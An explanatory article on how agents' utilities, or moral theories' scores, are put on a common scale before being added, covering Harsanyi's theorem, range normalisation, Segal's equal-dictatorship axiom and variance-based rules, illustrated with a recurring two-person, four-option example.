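# Putting agents' utilities on a common scale before adding them: random-dictator and optimiser-based baselines

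## Why utilities need a common scale before they are added

When a group's members want different things, one old proposal for choosing an option, central to utilitarian ethics and much of welfare economics, is to assign a number, called a utility, to how much each member values each option, then choose the option with the largest total. A utility function represents one agent's preferences over outcomes and over gambles between outcomes. It has no natural unit, because nothing in a person's preferences determines whether her favourite option should get a 10 or a 10,000. Like amounts in two currencies, two people's utilities can't be meaningfully added until someone chooses an exchange rate.

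Here "normalisation" means a rule that picks a unit for each agent's utility so that the utilities can be added. Many normalisations measure how much an agent has to gain relative to a baseline, which is an outcome or a lottery. Since the 1950s economists and philosophers have proposed different baselines: the agent's worst outcome, an average option, the lottery that picks an agent at random and carries out that agent's favourite option (the "random dictator"), and more recently the outcome that the decision-maker adding the utilities will itself bring about. The choice of baseline can change which option has the highest total even when nobody's preferences change.

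### What a utility number means

The modern notion of utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s how to derive numerical utilities from an agent's attitudes to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the construction with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas best, strawberries less and coconuts least. The banana gets a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. The strawberry's utility is the probability of getting the banana in a gamble between a banana and a coconut that the person finds exactly as good as a strawberry for sure. If that gamble gives an even chance of each, the strawberry gets 0.5. If a 10% chance of the banana is enough, it gets 0.1.

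The method works for any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two prospects (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers A to C (transitivity), and some gamble between A and C is better than B while another is worse (continuity). Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which of them it prefers (independence). Each outcome can then be given one number, its utility, so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

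The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, though. Any two numbers would have worked, as long as the banana got the larger one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Changing a changes the unit and changing b moves the zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve only the ratios between differences in utility. For example, if the strawberry's utility is a tenth of the way from the coconut's to the banana's on one scale, it is a tenth of the way on every other scale that represents the same preferences.

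It makes sense to compare the sizes of two gains for the same person. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) explains that if someone gains more in moving from P to P′ than in moving from Q to Q′, this means that he prefers an even gamble on P′ and Q to an even gamble on Q′ and P. His preferences between gambles provide no corresponding way to compare his gain with somebody else's.

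### Two agents and four options

Take a group of two, Ana and Ben, who must choose one of four options or a lottery between them.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Raw sum | Sum with Ben's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| D | −30 | 0 | −30 | −30 |

The entries are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so they describe preferences over lotteries. Ana's 4 for C means that she is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. Her −30 for D means that she is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of D. Ben is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of A. Nobody would choose D, because it is terrible for Ana and no better than A for Ben.

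The compromise C has the highest raw sum, at 11, against 10 each for A and B. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 3, B has the highest sum instead. But Ben would still accept and refuse the same gambles, so the tripled column describes him as well as the original did.

Moving Ben's zero, however, does not change the ranking. Adding 100 to each of his original numbers makes the totals 110, 110, 111 and 70, in the same order as before. A constant added to one agent's utility raises every option's total by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison between any two options. Harsanyi distinguishes here between levels and differences. Adding utilities requires that a unit of gain for one person be comparable with a unit of gain for another, but not that their zero points be comparable. His example is a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. To decide which friend should have it, one asks who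 would gain the most from going, not who is happier to begin with. A rule that prioritises whoever is worst off must instead compare levels, and can ignore the sizes of gains.

The result for Ana and Ben depends only on w, Ben's weight relative to Ana's. Option A scores 10, B scores 10w, and C scores 4 + 7w. C beats A when w is above 6/7 (about 0.86) and beats B when w is below 4/3 (about 1.33), so C has the highest total between these values. A has the highest total when w is below 6/7, and B does when w is above 4/3. D loses at any positive weight. Allowing lotteries doesn't change this, because a lottery's total is an average of its options' totals and cannot exceed the highest of them.

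### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Harsanyi gave the best-known argument that, despite this difficulty, a rational and minimally benevolent decision-maker has little choice but to add utilities. He opens his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by conceding that the naive picture of social welfare, as a sum of utilities one can intuitively measure and compare, had not withstood criticism. He then derives a sum from much weaker assumptions.

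Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives three conditions which together imply that a group ranks lotteries by a sum of its members' utilities. The first two are that the group's ranking and each individual's ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The third is a Pareto condition, which says that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. If some utility function has already been chosen for each person, the sum is a weighted sum of those functions. The weights can be dropped if each person's utility is expressed in a suitably chosen unit.

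Gustafsson and Kowalczyk again use fruit to explain the proof, now with two people who both like bananas best and coconuts least. On the group's scale, both getting bananas counts as 1 and both getting coconuts counts as 0. To find the group value of giving the first person an apple and the second a strawberry, they compare two coin tosses. In the first toss, heads gives them the apple and the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives the first person the apple and the second a coconut, and tails gives the first a coconut and the second the strawberry. In both tosses, each person has an even chance of the better fruit or a coconut, so each is indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto condition the group must be too. The value of giving both fruits together therefore equals the value of giving the apple alone (while the other person gets a coconut)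 plus the value of giving the strawberry alone. The apple alone is worth a·w₁, where a is the first person's own utility for an apple and w₁ is the group value of giving that person a banana while the other gets a coconut. The strawberry alone is likewise worth s·w₂, so the total is a·w₁ + s·w₂.

Somebody who cares about equality may well object to the coin toss example. The first toss always leaves the two people with similar outcomes and the second never does, yet the Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between them. Greaves notes that a belief in the intrinsic value of equality is a principled reason to reject the condition. Even if one accepts the argument, it does not determine w₁ and w₂. Both must be positive, and in this case they must add up to 1, since both people getting bananas is worth 1. Any such pair satisfies the theorem, including 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and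 0.01.

D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, list three difficulties with the weights. In Harsanyi's original version, which assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever everybody is, a weight could be zero or negative. The stronger Pareto condition rules this out. The weights might also fail to be unique. They are unique only if, for each individual, there is some pair of lotteries between which that individual has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Ana and Ben meet this requirement. Only Ana has a preference between A and D, and only Ben has one between C and the lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, since he values C at 7 and the lottery at 6.

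Their third difficulty is the serious one here, that nothing so far makes the weights independent of the utility functions they multiply. Uniqueness means only that a given group ranking corresponds to one set of weights, and it doesn't determine which ranking to adopt. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a planner could give almost no weight to people whose preference between two options the planner considers bad taste, or could give extra weight to people with unusual preferences in order to protect minorities. Both planners would satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Similarly, an arbitrator who chooses C for Ana and Ben reveals a relative weight between 6/7 and 4/3, and one who chooses B reveals a weight of at least 4/3, but both choices are consistent with the theorem.

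Requiring equal treatment does not by itself put utilities on a common scale. D'Aspremont and Mongin prove a version of the theorem in which all the weights must be equal if the ranking stays the same when people swap utility numbers with one another. Their framework, however, already assumes a common unit, since it lets each person's utilities shift by a separate constant but multiplies everybody's by the same factor. Without a common unit, the result of equal weighting depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. C wins when the two columns of the table are weighted equally, but B wins if Ben's utilities are tripled first. The units must therefore be settled before everyone can be counted equally. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi against the separate charge that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility does not measure well-being, concedes this point. By her account, his theorems establish weighted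 utilitarianism at most.

### Setting the weights with a baseline

There are broadly two ways to set a common scale. Harsanyi treated comparison between people as a matter of fact that is hard to get right. He supposed that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so a person's utility is a function of their circumstances and the traits that upbringing, genes and experience have produced. He admitted that our estimates of this function are poor, especially for people from a very different culture, but insisted that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. The other way is normalisation, which uses the preferences alone and fixes the units by rule. It requires no knowledge of anyone's inner life, but it cannot reflect it when one of two people with the same preferences feels everything more intensely.

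The normalisations that matter here share a form. For each agent, pick a high reference point, usually the agent's favourite option, and a baseline that the agent likes less. Then

weight = 1 / (utility at the high reference point − utility at the baseline).

The rule multiplies each agent's utility by this weight and adds the results. We can call the difference in the denominator the agent's gap, and the rule makes every gap equal to exactly one unit after weighting. The original units cancel out. If Ben's utilities triple, his gap triples and his weight falls to a third of what it was, so the same option wins.

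The result now depends on the choice of baseline. Ben's relative weight w is Ana's gap divided by Ben's gap, so C wins when that ratio lies between 6/7 and 4/3. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline is an even chance of A and D. Ana's utility for this lottery is −10 and Ben's is 0. The gaps between these utilities and those of their favourite options are 20 and 10, so w is 2 and B has the highest weighted sum. Including D in the baseline, although nobody would choose it, has changed the decision from C to B by widening Ana's gap and so lowering her weight. Range normalisation, which uses each agent's worst option as the baseline, lowers her relative weight further. The formula can also fail. If the baseline is A, Ana's gap is zero and she has no finite weight, and if it is only slightly worse than A, her weight is enormous.

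So far, the baseline has set an exchange rate between agents, but it can also be used to set a floor below which no agent may fall. For example, using an even chance of A and D to set the exchange rate changes the choice from C to B. If the same baseline is used as a floor instead, Ana must get at least −10 and Ben at least 0. This excludes D but leaves A, B and C available, so C is still chosen because it has the highest raw sum.

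A higher floor does change the best choice. If w stays at 2 and Ana is guaranteed a utility of 2, B gives her too little, and the best permitted choice is a lottery with an even chance of B and C, which gives her exactly 2 and Ben 8.5. Maximising an unconstrained sum never requires a lottery, but a floor can make one the best choice. A floor also makes the zero points matter again, because it guarantees an agent a particular level of utility. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fallback, depends on a baseline that works as a floor. Using a baseline this way requires a reason why the agent is entitled to that much, for instance that she could get it by walking away. Using one to set an exchange rate requires a reason why one agent's gap should count for as much as another's, and an outcome that could never happen might conceivably provide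 that reason.

The same formal problem arises for one person who is unsure which of two moral theories is true and may want to weight each theory's recommendations by its probability. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats comparing choice-worthiness between theories (how much there is to be said for an option, according to each) as formally analogous to comparing utility between people. If the two columns of the table are the scores that two theories give the options, and each theory has a probability of one half, then each option's expected choice-worthiness is half its raw sum, and C wins. If the second theory's numbers are tripled, B wins, although the person is no more confident in that theory. The probabilities measure confidence in the theories and don't determine the units of their scores. An exchange rate carries over directly to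 moral theories, but a floor carries over less easily because a theory has no welfare to protect.

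## Early measuring points, 1950s to 2000: best and worst outcomes, and dictatorship

The simplest normalisation sets every agent's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and keeps everything in between in proportion:

normalised utility = (utility − utility of the worst option) / (utility of the best option − utility of the worst option).

This is range normalisation, or the zero-one rule, and the denominator is the agent's range. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, trace it to the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values*, where Arrow credits Kaplan with the suggestion. Economists call ranking options by the sum of these rescaled utilities "relative utilitarianism".

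The case for the rule is that it treats everyone alike. Moving from an agent's worst outcome to their best counts as one unit for every agent, and nobody gains influence by expressing the same preferences in larger numbers. The rule also keeps the information that each agent's attitudes to risk reveal, which a vote based on rank order would discard. For example, Ben places C seven-tenths of the way from A to B, and C stays there after rescaling.

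In the example, Ana's utilities run from −30 to 10, a range of 40, and Ben's run from 0 to 10, a range of 10. The table shows the rescaled utilities, first with all four options and then without D.

| Option | Ana, with D | Ben, with D | Sum | Ana, without D | Ben, without D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.7 | 1.55 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
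| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

With D on the list, B wins. Without it, Ana's range shrinks to 10, the two agents' original units count equally, and C wins.

### An option nobody wants

Nobody would choose D, and deleting it wouldn't change how Ana or Ben compares the other three options, yet its presence makes B win. D needn't be as bad as −30 to have this effect. Any option that Ana values below about −3.3 would make B win, provided it doesn't also widen Ben's range.

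It is also odd that listing D reduces Ana's influence, since she is the one who would suffer under it. If we replace D with an option E that is worth 0 to Ana and −30 to Ben, Ben's range is 40 and Ana's is 10, so A wins. If both D and E are on the list, the ranges are equal again and C wins. Somebody who controlled the list could therefore get A, B or C chosen by deciding which terrible options to include.

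Arrow made this objection himself. As d'Aspremont and Gevers report it, adding an option that everyone considers worst can "play havoc at the top of the social ranking". Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how its members compare those two, would prevent this but is too strong. His impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining all possible preferences into a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto condition unless one person dictates the result. Börgers and Choo note that Amartya Sen extended the theorem to von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences. Any rule that works from preferences alone, satisfies the Pareto condition and avoids dictatorship must therefore sometimes let a third option affect the comparison between two others.

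Options that nobody can bring about should sometimes affect the choice. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options considered, each child's range runs from one to the other, and x wins by 4 to 1. We can then add four unavailable options, in each of which a different one of the healthy children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. If the last toy is worth a thousandth of the difference between death and 1,001 toys, x now scores 4 and y scores 4.995. The added options extend each healthy child's range to include death, which makes clear how little the extra toy matters to them.

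D differs from the disasters on the children's list because it is a disaster only for Ana, while that list contains a matching disaster for each child. D shows that Ana has little at stake between A, B and C compared with what could happen to her, but Ben may fear something just as much that is not on the list. d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that Arrow's objection loses its force if preferences stay fixed and the list already includes an outcome that is the worst imaginable for everyone, even an infeasible one. Adding D would then not widen anyone's range.

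This removes the dependence on the list, but makes the decision depend on extreme and unlikely outcomes instead. If Ana's utility for the worst imaginable outcome were −30,000 and Ben's were −10,000, Ben's weight relative to Ana's would be about 3 and B would win. It seems strange for an ordinary choice between A, B and C to depend on how bad Ana and Ben consider the worst outcome they can imagine.

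Peitler and Schlag treat the two ways of fixing the range as separate rules and give axioms for each. One rule takes each agent's best and worst options from the menu of available options. The other takes them from all possible options. If D becomes unavailable but remains possible, the menu rule switches from B to C, while the other rule still chooses B.

Under both sets of axioms, removing an option must not change how the others rank if that option is "comparable" to them. An option is comparable to a set of others if each agent is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, though the lottery can differ between agents. C is comparable to A and B because Ana and Ben each find it as good as some lottery over those two, so removing C must not change how A and B rank. D is not comparable to the rest because no lottery over A, B and C is as bad for Ana as D, so removing D can change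 how they rank.

### Other symmetrical scales

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen argued that other ways to rescale utilities are just as even-handed as the zero-one rule, even when everyone agrees on the list of options. For instance, one could set each agent's worst option at 0 and choose the unit so that the utilities of all that agent's options add up to 1.

Without D, Ana's utilities of 10, 0 and 4 add up to 14, and Ben's 0, 10 and 7 add up to 17. Dividing each person's utilities by their total and then adding across the two people gives 0.71 for A, 0.70 for C and 0.59 for B, so A narrowly wins. The zero-one rule selected C from the same three options. Both rules apply one formula to everyone, so equal treatment is not a reason to prefer either one.

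In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman made the much stronger claim that the zero-one rule is the only possible rule if utility measures nothing but the satisfaction of preferences. The claim has some appeal, because when Ana gets A and Ben gets B, each has their favourite option and nothing on the list could satisfy either of them more. But the scale that makes each person's utilities add up to 1 gives Ana 0.71 for her favourite and Ben only 0.59 for his. If these numbers measured how fully their preferences were satisfied, Ana would be more satisfied with her favourite than Ben with his. Setting everyone's best options equal, and everyone's worst options equal, gives the zero-one rule.

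However, a rule for adding utilities only needs to compare gains, so a defender of another scale needn't accept that that scale's numbers measure levels of satisfaction. And even if the zero-one rule correctly measures how fully people's preferences are satisfied, it doesn't follow that satisfying each person's preferences matters equally. One person's options might run from a favourite brand of tea to a slightly worse one, while another's run from recovery to death, and the rule gives both a range of 1. Concluding that both ranges deserve the same weight requires a moral premise about whose gains matter, which the definition of utility as preference satisfaction doesn't provide.

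### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens set out general conditions on how a group's ranking should respond to its members' preferences, and proved that only the sum of zero-one utilities meets them. They did not argue that the scale itself is fair. One condition was an intricate form of continuity. Börgers and Choo later derived the same rule from simpler axioms by imagining that we can observe what a planner would choose for many different combinations of individual preferences.

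Their central idea is an exchange rate between people that doesn't use utility numbers. Suppose the planner shifts one percentage point of probability from Ana's worst option to her best, in a way that leaves everyone else indifferent. The exchange rate is the number of percentage points the planner would have to shift from Ben's best option to his worst to cancel this out. Under relative utilitarianism it is always one, for any two people and any preferences. With all four options available, a percentage point is worth 0.4 of Ana's original units and 0.1 of Ben's, so each of his units counts for four of hers.

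The first axiom, Pareto, implies, as in Harsanyi's theorem, that the planner maximises a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights, so no one is ignored. It still lets the weights vary in any way as people's preferences change, and the other three axioms limit this variation.

Separability requires the exchange rate between two people to depend only on the preferences of those two. If Cara joins the group and largely agrees with Ana, a planner who wanted to protect minorities might give Ben extra weight because he is now outnumbered, but separability rules this out. Harsanyi had defended a similar condition by arguing that social choices should depend only on the interests of the individuals affected, and not on any separate interests of the state or of "impersonal cultural values".

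With three or more people, separability implies that each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences. The exchange rates from Ana to Ben, from Ben to Cara and from Cara back to Ana must multiply to 1, like exchange rates between three currencies. If only Ben's preferences change, the rate between Cara and Ana stays the same, so the changes in Ben's rates with each of them must cancel out. His rate with Ana cannot depend on Cara's preferences, and his rate with Cara cannot depend on Ana's. Since the two changes are equal in size, that size can depend only on Ben's preferences. In a group of two, the axiom has no effect because there is no third person whose preferences could be irrelevant.

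Without the invariance axiom, a planner could still give someone less weight for having bad taste. Suppose everyone except Ben is indifferent between three options, and Ben ranks one of them between the other two. The middle option is then redundant, since everyone is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other two. If Ben comes to like the middle option somewhat more or less, but still ranks it between the others and keeps his other preferences, the axiom requires his exchange rates with everyone else to stay the same.

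This implies that Ben's weight is the same for every set of preferences he might have, including those the planner finds distasteful. We can turn any set into any other by changing his utility for one option at a time, always keeping some other option at 1 and another at 0. Because his weight doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences, we can suppose at each step that everyone else is indifferent between the three options involved. Invariance then implies that the step leaves his weight unchanged.

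Anonymity, the last axiom, requires the planner to treat people symmetrically. The other axioms alone would allow Ben's weight to be permanently twice Ana's because of who he is. Adding anonymity makes all the weights equal, so the planner must be a relative utilitarian.

The idea of redundancy provides an answer to Sen that an appeal to symmetry could not. On the scale that makes each agent's utilities add up to 1, A narrowly beat C. Adding an exact copy of A, Ana's favourite option, raises her total from 14 to 24 while Ben's stays at 17, so B now wins with 0.59, against 0.58 for C and 0.42 for A. The copy doesn't affect the choice under the zero-one rule, because everyone's best and worst utilities stay the same. It can affect the choice under a later proposal, which divides utilities by their spread across the list. But none of these axioms prevents D from affecting the choice, because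 D is not redundant.

The theorem also requires at least three agents and more than six times as many options as agents, so it doesn't apply to Ana and Ben and their four options. Börgers and Choo prove it only for a specially constructed set of preferences, in which no two people ever have identical preferences, and leave open whether a natural version covers all von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences. They present it as a description of a planner's choices and take no position on whether a planner ought to satisfy the axioms. Anyone using it to defend the zero-one rule therefore has to argue for separability and invariance independently. Someone who thinks that minorities deserve extra weight will reject separability, and the theorem gives them no reason to reconsider.

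Dhillon had published an earlier axiomatisation of her own in 1998, which replaced separability with a condition about combining the rankings of subgroups. d'Aspremont and Gevers gave a version of it in their survey. Börgers and Choo later found errors in both the statement and the proof of Dhillon's main result, and published a counterexample. They say they don't know whether the result can be repaired. They also corrected Dhillon and Mertens's claim that one of their 1999 axioms, a weak form of monotonicity, implies that a person's weight depends only on that person's preferences. An example two pages later in the 1999 paper disproves the claim. The example shows what could happen without the continuity axiom, so it doesn't refute Dhillon and Mertens's theorem.

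### When all dictatorships are equally bad

The economist Uzi Segal considered a society that has a stock of goods, the endowment, to divide among its members. The axioms in his paper *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (2000) imply that the best policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each person's weight is one divided by the most utility that person could get from the endowment. The key axiom is that everyone agrees that all dictatorships, in which one person always gets everything, are equally bad.

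People care who gets everything when they think of their own consumption. In an earlier version of the paper, Segal (1996) assumed that individuals have two kinds of preferences, one over their own consumption and another over social policies. A policy specifies how to divide the goods for every endowment that society might have. Ana can want all the goods for herself and still judge that a policy giving her everything is no better than one giving Ben everything.

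The weights follow from the key axiom in a few lines once we have a weighted sum. Take a single endowment, let each person care only about their own share, and set the utility of getting nothing at 0. If Ana gets everything, the weighted sum is her weight times her utility for the whole endowment, because everyone else contributes 0. If Ben gets everything, it is his weight times his utility for the whole endowment. The two dictatorships are equally bad, so these products must be equal. If we set their common value at 1, then

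weight = 1 / (utility of having the whole endowment).

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 loaves of bread to divide. Ben's utility is the number of loaves he gets, and Ana's is the square root of the number she gets, so each additional loaf adds less to her utility than the one before. All 100 loaves would be worth 100 to Ben and 10 to Ana, so their weights are 1/100 and 1/10. The weighted sum is highest when Ana gets 25 loaves and Ben gets 75, which gives 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. An even split would give about 1.21.

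As with any baseline rule, the chosen policy does not depend on how we scaled the utilities. Tripling Ben's numbers also triples his utility for the whole endowment, so his weight falls to 1/300 and the weighted sums stay the same. By contrast, maximising the unweighted sum gives Ana a quarter of a loaf and Ben the rest with the original numbers, but gives Ana every loaf if we divide Ben's numbers by 100.

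When people care only about their own shares and every division is possible, each person's worst outcome is getting nothing and their best is getting everything. Segal's weights are then the zero-one weights, and Peitler and Schlag list his paper among the axiomatisations of relative utilitarianism. Segal derives the weights by holding preferences fixed and varying what there is to divide, whereas Börgers and Choo hold the options fixed and vary preferences. His setting also removes the problem with D, because the endowment determines everybody's range. Nobody can widen Ana's range by mentioning an even worse division, since she cannot receive less than nothing.

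The four options in the original example are not divisions of goods, so Segal's theorem doesn't cover them, but we can still use its key axiom. If Ana could dictate the choice, she would pick A, and if Ben could, he would pick B. Treating the two dictatorships as equally bad means giving A and B the same weighted sum, so 10 = 10w, where w is Ben's relative weight, and w = 1. C then wins whether or not D is on the list, since neither Ana nor Ben would pick D. Random-dictator normalisation, which appeared in 2019, gives the same weights here and in the division of the loaves.

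Segal says his result requires only minimal concern for others, but the agreement he asks for is itself a comparison between people. It implies that having everything rather than nothing matters as much for Ana as for Ben. This seems reasonable for the loaves. But suppose the endowment is a single dose of medicine that would save Ana's life, while Ben would merely enjoy its taste. There are only two ways to allocate it, and both are dictatorships in Segal's sense. If they are equally bad, society should be indifferent between saving Ana and giving Ben a pleasant drink. Most people would reject that, relying on knowledge about Ana and Ben that is not contained in Ana's and Ben's preferences over who gets the dose.

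## Normalising by the spread of utilities, 2000 to 2020

In 2000, the year of Segal's paper, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for a different purpose, to help people who are unsure which moral theory is true. According to Brian Weatherson's review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Lockhart starts from the principle that we should do whatever we are most confident is permissible. On this principle, someone who suspects that eating meat is wrong but is sure that eating tofu is fine should eat the tofu. If rightness comes in degrees, Lockhart thinks we should maximise expected rightness instead.

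This requires a common scale. Lockhart's "principle of equity among moral theories" supplies one by applying range normalisation to the theories in each decision. Lockhart compared this to an election, which counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel.

Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that two theories can have very different amounts at stake in the same decision. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), he added that the principle was arbitrary, asking why it should equalise the best and worst options rather than the best and the average.

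Fairness may also be the wrong standard here, since theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, accept this point for theories that we can compare. If one such theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. But if there is no fact about how two theories compare, neither has more at stake than the other, and we still have to decide what to do.

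Their example is average and total utilitarianism, which rank worlds by average and by total wellbeing. If we assume that the two agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will settle almost every question about a population of billions, because only totals grow with the population. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism will settle almost everything. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord want a scale that gives theories "equal say", meaning that a theory's influence depends only on its probability.

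Equal say makes more immediate sense for Ana and Ben, whom we can treat unfairly, although Sepielli's point about stakes applies to them too.

### Six ways to measure spread

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord treated Sepielli's question as a proposal and compared it with Lockhart's rule, Sen's rule and three new ones. Each rule measures how far apart an agent's utilities are and rescales them so that this measure is 1 for every agent. The table gives Ben's weight relative to Ana's under each rule, with the winning option in brackets.

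| Normalisation | What it sets to 1 | With D | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best option minus worst | 4.00 (B) | 1.00 (C) |
| Mean-max | Best option minus average | 2.43 (B) | 1.23 (C) |
| Mean-min | Average minus worst option | 6.12 (B) | 0.82 (A) |
| Mean absolute difference | Average difference between two options | 3.35 (B) | 1.00 (C) |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median | 2.59 (B) | 1.00 (C) |
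| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 3.52 (B) | 0.98 (C) |

Sepielli suggested mean-max normalisation. With all four options, Ana's average utility is −4 and Ben's is 4.25. Each values their favourite at 10, so the gaps between their average and maximum utilities are 14 and 5.75, and Ben's relative weight is 14/5.75, or about 2.43. This is above 4/3, so B wins. Without D, the gaps are 5.33 and 4.33, and Ben's relative weight is 1.23, which is below 4/3, so C wins.

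For variance normalisation, we square the distance between each option's utility and the agent's average. Ana's squared distances are 196, 16, 64 and 676, which average 238. Ben's squared distances average 19.2. These averages are the variances. They are in squared units, so we divide each agent's utilities by the square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, which is 15.4 for Ana and 4.4 for Ben. Ben's weight is then 3.52 and B wins. Without D, the standard deviations are 4.11 for Ana and 4.19 for Ben, so his weight is 0.98 and C wins.

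Mean-min normalisation is Sen's rule in another form. If everyone's worst option has utility 0 and everyone has the same number of options, making each person's utilities add up to 1 also gives everyone the same average utility.

All six rules choose B when D is on the list, so using another measure of spread doesn't answer Arrow's objection.

### Cases in which the older rules fail

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tested the rules on theories with different patterns of scores. A "top-heavy" theory puts most options near the top of its scale and a few far below, while a "bottom-heavy" theory does the opposite. With ten options, a top-heavy theory might give nine a score of 10 and one a score of 0, while a bottom-heavy theory gives nine a 0 and one a 10. The best option is 1 above average on the first theory and 9 above average on the second, so mean-max normalisation gives the top-heavy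 theory nine times the weight of the bottom-heavy one. Mean-min normalisation does the reverse.

The authors reject both rules because they see no reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare triumphs. Someone who thinks avoiding disasters matters more might welcome the asymmetry in mean-max.

Range normalisation treats mirror images alike but has trouble comparing "bipolar" theories with "outlier" theories. A bipolar theory puts nearly all options into two groups, such as the permitted and the forbidden. An outlier theory rates most options about the same, with a few that are extremely good or bad. If the bipolar theory gives five options a 0 and five a 10, and the outlier theory gives one a 0, one a 10 and eight a 5, their ranges are equal. Their standard deviations are 5 and 2.24, so variance normalisation gives the outlier theory more than twice the weight of the bipolar one.

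In one example, Sophie has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, lying is as wrong on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should therefore not lie, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

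Under variance normalisation, Sophie may lie only if extreme outcomes are very rare. Suppose she can save four relatives by lying, and the absolutist theory forbids half of all options. The lie is then two standard deviations worse than a permitted option on the absolutist scale. Once both theories are weighted by her confidence in them, saving four lives outweighs this only if one standard deviation on the utilitarian scale is less than about 200 lives. For the standard deviation to be that small, outcomes as extreme as ten billion lives can make up no more than roughly one option in 2.5 million billion. So the case counts against range normalisation, but it supports variance normalisation only given a particular view about which options are common.

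### Two definitions of equal say

Since examples cannot settle the matter, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord gave two formal definitions of equal say. The first measures an agent's say by how far the agent is from indifference. An agent who finds every option equally good has no influence on a weighted sum, and multiplying an agent's utilities by a larger number increases both their influence and their distance from indifference.

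Without D, Ana's utilities can be plotted as the point (10, 0, 4) in three-dimensional space. The points of indifference, such as (0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5), form a straight line. The one nearest to Ana's point has her average utility in every position, (4.67, 4.67, 4.67). The distance between the two points is the square root of 5.33² + 4.67² + 0.67², or 7.12, by Pythagoras's theorem. The same calculation gives 7.26 for Ben. This distance is always the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options, so making everyone's distance equal also makes everyone's variance equal.

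Measuring distance differently gives a different rule. If we add up the distances along each axis, as when walking through a grid of streets, we get the median-deviation rule. If we count only the largest of those distances, we get range normalisation. Ordinary distance has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions in the space alike, but the authors concede that it isn't obviously the right choice. This advantage seems unrelated to fairness, since rotating the space mixes Ana's utility for A with her utility for B.

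The second definition comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the probability that their vote decides the election, assuming that every combination of the other votes is equally likely. For moral theories, the corresponding question is what would happen if we became very slightly more confident in one theory without knowing how our confidence is divided among the others.

Suppose B is ahead of A, and we add a small probability p to a theory that favours A. This changes the difference between their totals by about p times the theory's difference between A and B, so A wins if B's lead was smaller than that. When p is small, the probability of this is proportional to the theory's difference between A and B, and near-ties among three options are rare enough to ignore. If we also have no reason to expect any one pair of options to be closer than another, a theory's power to change the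 winner is proportional to the sum of its differences over all pairs. Giving theories equal power therefore leads to mean-absolute-difference normalisation.

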